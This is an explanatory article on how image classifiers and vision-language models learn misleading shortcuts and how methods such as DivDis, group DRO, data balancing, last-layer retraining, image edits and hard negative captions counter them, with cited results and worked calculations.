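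Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time. An ambiguous image should usually get more than one label. But this guarantee assumes that new images are statistically similar to the old ones, which is false when, for example, foxes appear for the first time. A 5% error rate is also too high if a single mistake can be serious.

### Training rules to disagree

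In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) made the idea practical for neural networks by looking for a few competing rules instead of all of them. Their method, DivDis, needs a labelled training set and a set of unlabelled images from where the model will be used. In their example, the training set shows cows on grass and camels on sand. The aim is to learn one rule based on the animal and another based on the ground, then choose between them using the label of a single image of a cow in the desert.

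The network has a shared body and two or more final stages, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

Σ L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ R(f_i)

The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labelled images. R keeps a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the extra terms. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pile:

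I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers a and b, and I is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Suppose the pile has equal numbers of water birds and land birds, half of each on water and half on land. If both heads use the background, they always agree and I is log 2, or 0.69. If one uses the background and the other uses the bird, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time and I is zero. A second head that reversed the first head's answers would disagree on every picture, but I would again be 0.69. The loss therefore favours a second head that uses a different cue over one that reverses the first head's answers.

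To choose between the heads, the developer labels the images on which the heads' predictions differ most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, though in some experiments one was enough. They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no exceptions.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
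| Two separately trained networks, better one chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss | 47.1% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row confirms that asking about images on which ordinary networks disagree is a weak approach, because neither network had learned to rely mainly on the bird. DivDis, using four labels, also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

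DivDis did less well in other tests. On the usual version of CelebA, which contains a few exceptions, it reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy, while JTT, which gives extra weight to training errors, reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned both with group labels. The researchers also made collages of four small pictures, any of which was enough to determine the label. With four heads, the best head for the easiest picture, a handwritten digit, was right 99.4% of the time. The best head for the hardest, a small photograph, was right 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, so DivDis can miss a cue that is hard to learn.

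In X-rays of collapsed lungs, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve for patients without a chest drain from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the drains beforehand.

### Which disagreements matter

The mix of images in the unlabelled pile strongly affects the result. If the background rule and the bird rule agree on 90% of the pile instead of half, I is 0.37. The loss then pushes the second head away from the bird rule and towards something less related to the background. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this with pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle. DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right for half of the pile. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image, worked best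 when the shortcut was always wrong. With a less suitable mix, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy.

The starting network mattered almost as much. Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis with different networks. On the Waterbirds test without exceptions, the second-best network reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4%, even though they assumed a perfect choice between the heads. Going from two heads to five did not help. They also could not pick a good network by its ImageNet score, because the network with the highest score did badly in every case.

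Benoit and colleagues show mathematically why adding more rules does not solve the problem. With two categories, a flexible network can fit the training set and still label n new images in any of 2ⁿ ways. They prove that there can be 2n − 1 rules, every two of which agree on at most half of the new images, and none of which does better than guessing. Disagreement helps only if something else, such as the network's earlier training, makes the intended rule one of the likely candidates.

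People also have to decide which disagreements are worth labeling. Two heads of a dog detector might disagree on foxes, but also on puppies, blurred pictures or cartoon dogs. The images with the largest disagreement come first in the queue, whether or not an error on them would matter in use. For some, such as the cartoon dogs, the developer may not have decided on the right label.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) describes a newer method that depends less on a particular mix. It trains rules to disagree confidently on some of the unlabelled images and lets them agree on the rest. The paper reports that the method matches or outperforms earlier ones when the shortcut is perfect in the training data, and that it still works when there are exceptions. Like DivDis, it needs unlabelled images in which the competing cues don't appear together, so a developer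 with no images of foxes would still have to find some.

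## Adding the missing examples and what it changes

A builder who has collected fox pictures can add them to the training set and retrain. This may not help much, because a few hundred foxes among tens of thousands of other pictures barely change the average loss, and a large network can memorise them. Much research is therefore about how to give contrasting cases more influence.

### Comparing look-alikes directly

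In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much more a network learns from close look-alikes than from random negatives. They started with a ResNet-50 that identified 85.83% of test pictures of 200 bird species, and left it unchanged. They then trained a second network, the comparator, to estimate whether two pictures show the same species.

For each training picture, the comparator's positive examples were similar pictures of the same species. Its negative examples came from the wrong species that the classifier ranked highest for that picture. After training, the comparator compares a new picture with the nearest training picture from each of the classifier's ten most probable species, and the system multiplies the two networks' scores for each species. Suppose the classifier gives 50% to the Caspian tern and 40% to the elegant tern, and the comparator gives them 0.3 and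 0.9. The products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the answer changes to elegant tern.

The combined system reached 88.59% when the comparator's negatives were look-alikes and 86.55% when they came from random species, so look-alikes produced nearly four times the gain over the classifier alone. The experiment shows that pictures of a look-alike are more useful when training compares them with what it resembles. It does not measure the effect of adding a missing species, because the classifier's training set already included every species. With the same type of network, the full method gained only 1.3 points on cars and 0.5 on dogs, and it took about seven times as long to run.

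### Giving rare groups more weight

If the training set already has a few contrasting cases, a builder can make them count for more. In Waterbirds, for example, only 56 training images show water birds on land. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss on the worst group, an approach called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise over f: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

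The sum runs over the n_g training images in group g. The procedure keeps a weight for each group during training. It multiplies the weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.1 and 2.0, and η is 0.01. After 100 updates of both, the weights are in the ratio e^1.9 to 1, so the harder group has 87% of the total.

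Group DRO has little effect once a network has memorised its training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, its accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, the hair-colour task, was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every exception, raised this to 86.7%.

Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. To adjust for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C set to 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 images of water birds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

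A much simpler method does about as well as group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded images at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this left 4 × 56 = 224 images, under 5% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, against 87.1% for group DRO in the same tests, a difference within the variation between runs. Since the network did better when trained on far fewer images, adding more with the original mix might not have helped.

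Both methods require someone to label the groups, and that person must already know that the background matters. Even methods that trained without group labels needed them in the validation set that builders use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over two image and two text benchmarks, fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

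### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted to about 500 held-out images, divided equally among the four groups. Because the network has 2,048 features for each image, they added a penalty that sets many of the new weights to zero.

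The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after each remedy. Group DRO and equal sampling, which draws from every group equally often during training, appear twice because two teams tested them.

| Remedy | Ordinary training, same study | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, original study | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Group DRO, later comparison | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Equal sampling, original study | 63.7% | 88.0% |
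| Equal sampling, later comparison | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| Discarding images to equalise groups | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 74.9% | 92.9% |

Results for ordinary training vary by more than 20 points between studies, while those for the remedies differ by less than six. The later comparison tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, including ordinary training, and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A large gain in one study may therefore be due as much to a poor result from ordinary training as to an effective remedy.

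Last-layer retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so it can succeed only if they already extract the true cue. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network on Waterbirds with all the exceptions removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network could recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them. In a network trained on the usual Waterbirds data, the score for a picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-cue calculation.

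Group DRO and balancing don't provide this evidence, because they adjust the whole network and may teach it the cue in the process.

The model may have learned the true cue during earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by varying the data used to train the earlier layers, then fitting the last layer on balanced images.

| Earlier layers trained on | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
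|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The collection itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the collection | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the network's ability to recognise birds came from ImageNet. Without it, the retrained network was barely better than guessing. CelebA has 34 times as many training images, and the network learned to recognise hair colour largely from those images, despite the shortcut.

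Retraining the last layer fails when the earlier layers have not learned the true cue. In the pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle, when the digit always matched the label, retraining recovered the vehicle about as poorly as it did from a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical images the method could improve results for the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

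Last-layer retraining takes little compute, so a builder can use it as a first test. If a few hundred balanced pictures of dogs and foxes fix the errors, the network already had the features it needed. If they don't, the network may need many more pictures or a better starting network. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

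### Editing the deciding feature

Photographs of a rare combination may be hard to find, but developers can sometimes make them by editing existing ones. Ideally, the edit changes only the feature that decides the label, as in the near misses from Winston's lessons on arches.

The two-cue calculation shows why such pairs are effective. An image of a water bird on water might have a background value of 3, a shape value of 1 and a label of +1. Replacing the bird with a land bird changes both the shape value and the label to −1 but leaves the background value at 3. Over the pair, label × background averages (3 − 3)/2 = 0, while label × shape averages (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent therefore changes only the weight on shape, however strong the background is.

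Real edits can leave unintended clues to the label. If a builder pastes foxes into dog photographs and labels the results "not dog", the pasted outlines also predict the label, and compression traces too faint for people to see may do the same. To avoid this shortcut, the builder can paste different dogs into other photographs in the same way and label those "dog".

An easier edit is to keep the object and change the misleading cue. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by changing the backgrounds of photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories. A ResNet-50 with its last layer fitted to the original photographs was right 92% of the time when the objects were on black backgrounds and 86% when they were on random ones. Fitting the layer to training pictures with random backgrounds improved accuracy on random backgrounds and on paintings used as backgrounds. When the training set also included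 the original photographs, the model kept most of its accuracy on those photographs too.

Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting, removes texture as a cue but largely preserves shape. Its effect on a network depends on whether texture is still a useful cue in some of the training images. In the table, shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape in test images where shape and texture conflict.

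| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Repainted photographs only | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary, then last layer on repainted | 34.0% | 65.1% |

Only the network that never trained on ordinary photographs relied mostly on shape, and it lost almost 16 points of accuracy on those photographs. Adding repainted photographs to the ordinary ones had a much smaller effect, presumably because texture was still a good way to identify the ordinary ones.

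### Hard negative captions

For vision-language models, a builder can edit the caption instead of the picture. CLIP's random training batches seldom contain a close alternative to the right caption, so a builder can add a hard negative caption, which is the right caption with a word or two changed to make it false. NegCLIP (2022) added captions with their words rearranged, so that "a horse eating grass" became "grass eating a horse". FG-CLIP (2025) used altered descriptions of individual regions of a picture.

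Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023), in *HNC*, generated more than 16 million captions for about 75,000 training images, using existing lists of the objects in each image and their attributes and positions. A program filled in a template to make a true caption, then replaced one item to make it false, for example by changing "left" to "right" in a caption that placed a bowl to the left of a cat. It took replacements from the same scene where possible, so that a model could not reject the caption just because it mentioned an absent object. It also matched the frequency of word combinations in true and false captions, since otherwise a model could identify the false ones without using the image.

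The researchers further trained ViLBERT, a 2019 model, on these captions. For comparison, they trained another copy on FOIL, an older and much smaller set in which false captions name a wrong object. The models had to decide whether a caption matched a picture, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Before | After FOIL | After the new captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions written by people to the new templates | 48.3% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
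| Whether something is present (VALSE) | 47.8% | 49.8% | 59.8% |
| Wrong object named (VALSE) | 46.0% | 77.0% | 51.8% |
| What a pronoun refers to (VALSE) | 49.9% | 50.1% | 47.2% |
| VALSE average | 48.8% | 50.9% | 53.0% |

Each set of captions helped most with the kinds of error it contained. The new captions produced an 18-point gain on matching tests but only a four-point gain overall on VALSE, a separate benchmark of language skills. FOIL's average on VALSE leaves out the wrong-object test. A builder who wants a model to tell two terns apart would probably need captions that contrast those terns, since captions about bowls and cats are unlikely to help much. But ViLBERT is far weaker than current models, which might transfer more from the same training.

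### How many contrasting cases are enough

A video game experiment is often cited as evidence that very few added examples are needed. In CoinRun, a program, or agent, guides a character past obstacles from the left end of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

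The number of coins collected understates this failure, because an agent can run into a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained this way got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A program that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.5%.

Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. When that share was 2%, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. The added positions don't have to cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere.

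But 2% is not a general threshold. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could be. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a result that shows why adding a small share of contrasting examples can fail. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops within ε of the best possible average. If α ≤ ε, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as fully trained. Similarly, an image classifier with 98% training accuracy could be getting every contrasting case wrong if those cases make up 1% of the images.

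With ordinary training, the missing kind of level had to make up about 10% of the training levels in two maze games and 1% in a third. The share can also matter strongly in image recognition, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with coloured digits. They sorted handwritten digits into five classes, gave each class its own colour, and varied how many training images had one of the other colours.

| Training images with another colour | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer retrained |
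|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| None | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any link between colour and class, ordinary training reached 94.5%. The 0.5% setting had about 270 exceptions, and they did not help the worst group in ordinary training. The network was small and trained for only five passes, so longer training might have helped it learn more from them. Retraining the last layer on images with random colours worked well even when the original training set had no exceptions, so how a builder uses contrasting cases can matter as much as how many there are.

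Favouring training cases that the current model handles badly can also reduce the number needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that resemble hard negative mining and favour levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods succeeded when separating levels made up 1% of the training levels, instead of 10%. The most advanced method calculated the best possible score exactly, and it kept working in all three games at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the same method had to estimate the best score, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

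These results don't establish how many fox pictures a builder should collect. It is safer to add them in batches, retraining the classifier each time and testing it on fox and dog pictures from sources not used in training, until the error rates stop falling.

### Curing one shortcut and strengthening another

Removing one misleading cue may lead a network to rely more on the next easiest one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a collection of images called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car against a background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of images.

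If a builder balances the backgrounds, the second object still predicts the car 95% of the time, and the network may rely on it even more than before. Once the background no longer predicts the car, gradient starvation stops suppressing what the network learns from the second object, and using that object becomes the quickest way to reduce the loss. Li and colleagues report that even methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced reliance on one but increased reliance on another.

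They also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the test pictures of them do. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs to reduce its use of texture.

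This looks like one shortcut replacing another, but the evidence is mixed. The watermark lowered overall accuracy by 17.3 points in the second network and 26.7 in the ordinary one. It raised the average probability of "carton" by 4.9 points in the second network and 7.6 in the ordinary one. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is six pictures.

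Balancing against every shortcut at once becomes impractical as the number of shortcuts grows. With two labels and k shortcuts that each take two values, there are 2^(k+1) groups. Ten shortcuts make 2,048 groups, and 50 pictures for each would require over 100,000 pictures, many showing combinations that rarely occur. Li and colleagues propose using several kinds of edited image together, one for each shortcut. This avoids labelling the groups, but the builder still has to know which shortcuts to edit.

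### Rejecting the real target

Training against look-alikes can also make a model reject too much. Kamath and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on hard negative captions often reject correct paraphrases. A model that has learned to reject captions with one changed word may do so even when the new word means the same thing. The remedy is to train on reworded captions that are still true too, just as Winston's program needed varied positive examples as well as near misses.

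Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in people when they asked volunteers whether a classifier had named a bird correctly. One group of 33 saw examples of only the suggested species, and another group of 27 saw one example from each of the five most probable species. The group that saw the look-alikes rejected more of the wrong answers (49%, compared with 22%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (80%, compared with 91%).

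Balancing also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%, and last-layer retraining lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2%. These averages are calculated for the training mix, where the background helps identify the bird. Someone whose photographs had that mix, and who cared only about total errors, would do better with the original network.

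Some rejected targets are only a side effect of the number of added negatives. Let π be the target's share of the training set. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that has learned accurate probabilities gives image x the log-odds

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln[P(x | target) / P(x | not target)] + ln[π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a builder starts with 1,000 dogs and 1,000 assorted other pictures, then adds 8,000 more assorted pictures. The dogs' share falls from 50% to 10%, and the last term changes by

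ln(0.1/0.9) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ −2.2

The odds of "dog" are therefore nine times lower for every image. A picture of a dog that used to score 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, now gets odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. If the program accepts pictures above 50%, it will reject this one, even though the classifier has learned nothing new about it.

The builder can correct for this without retraining by adding

ln[π_use / (1 − π_use)] − ln[π_train / (1 − π_train)]

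to the log-odds, where π_use is the target's share in use. If half of the pictures in use show dogs, the correction is +2.2 and the dog gets 80% again. If only 1% show dogs, the correction is about −2.4, because even 10% was too high a share.

This formula assumes that the added negatives have the same mix as the old ones. If all 8,000 are foxes, an accurate classifier's odds of "dog" for a picture of a sofa do not change, because the training set has as many dogs and sofas as before. The odds fall only for pictures that could be foxes, including some dogs. Suppose that, among pictures with pointed ears and a reddish coat, there are 90 dogs for every 10 foxes in use, but 90 dogs and 360 foxes in the training set. The classifier will give such pictures a 20% probability of "dog" instead of 90%. Adding 2.2 to every score would be too small a correction for these pictures, and the sofas need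 none. The builder can instead multiply each fox's loss by 1/36, so that the 360 foxes count as 10.

A uniform correction shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds, so it never changes which of two pictures scores higher. The builder can therefore test whether extra negatives made the classifier worse at recognising dogs. The test is to set the thresholds of the old and new classifiers so that both accept the same number of other animals, then compare the share of dogs each one finds. If the shares are equal, the new classifier is no worse, and the builder only needs to change its threshold.
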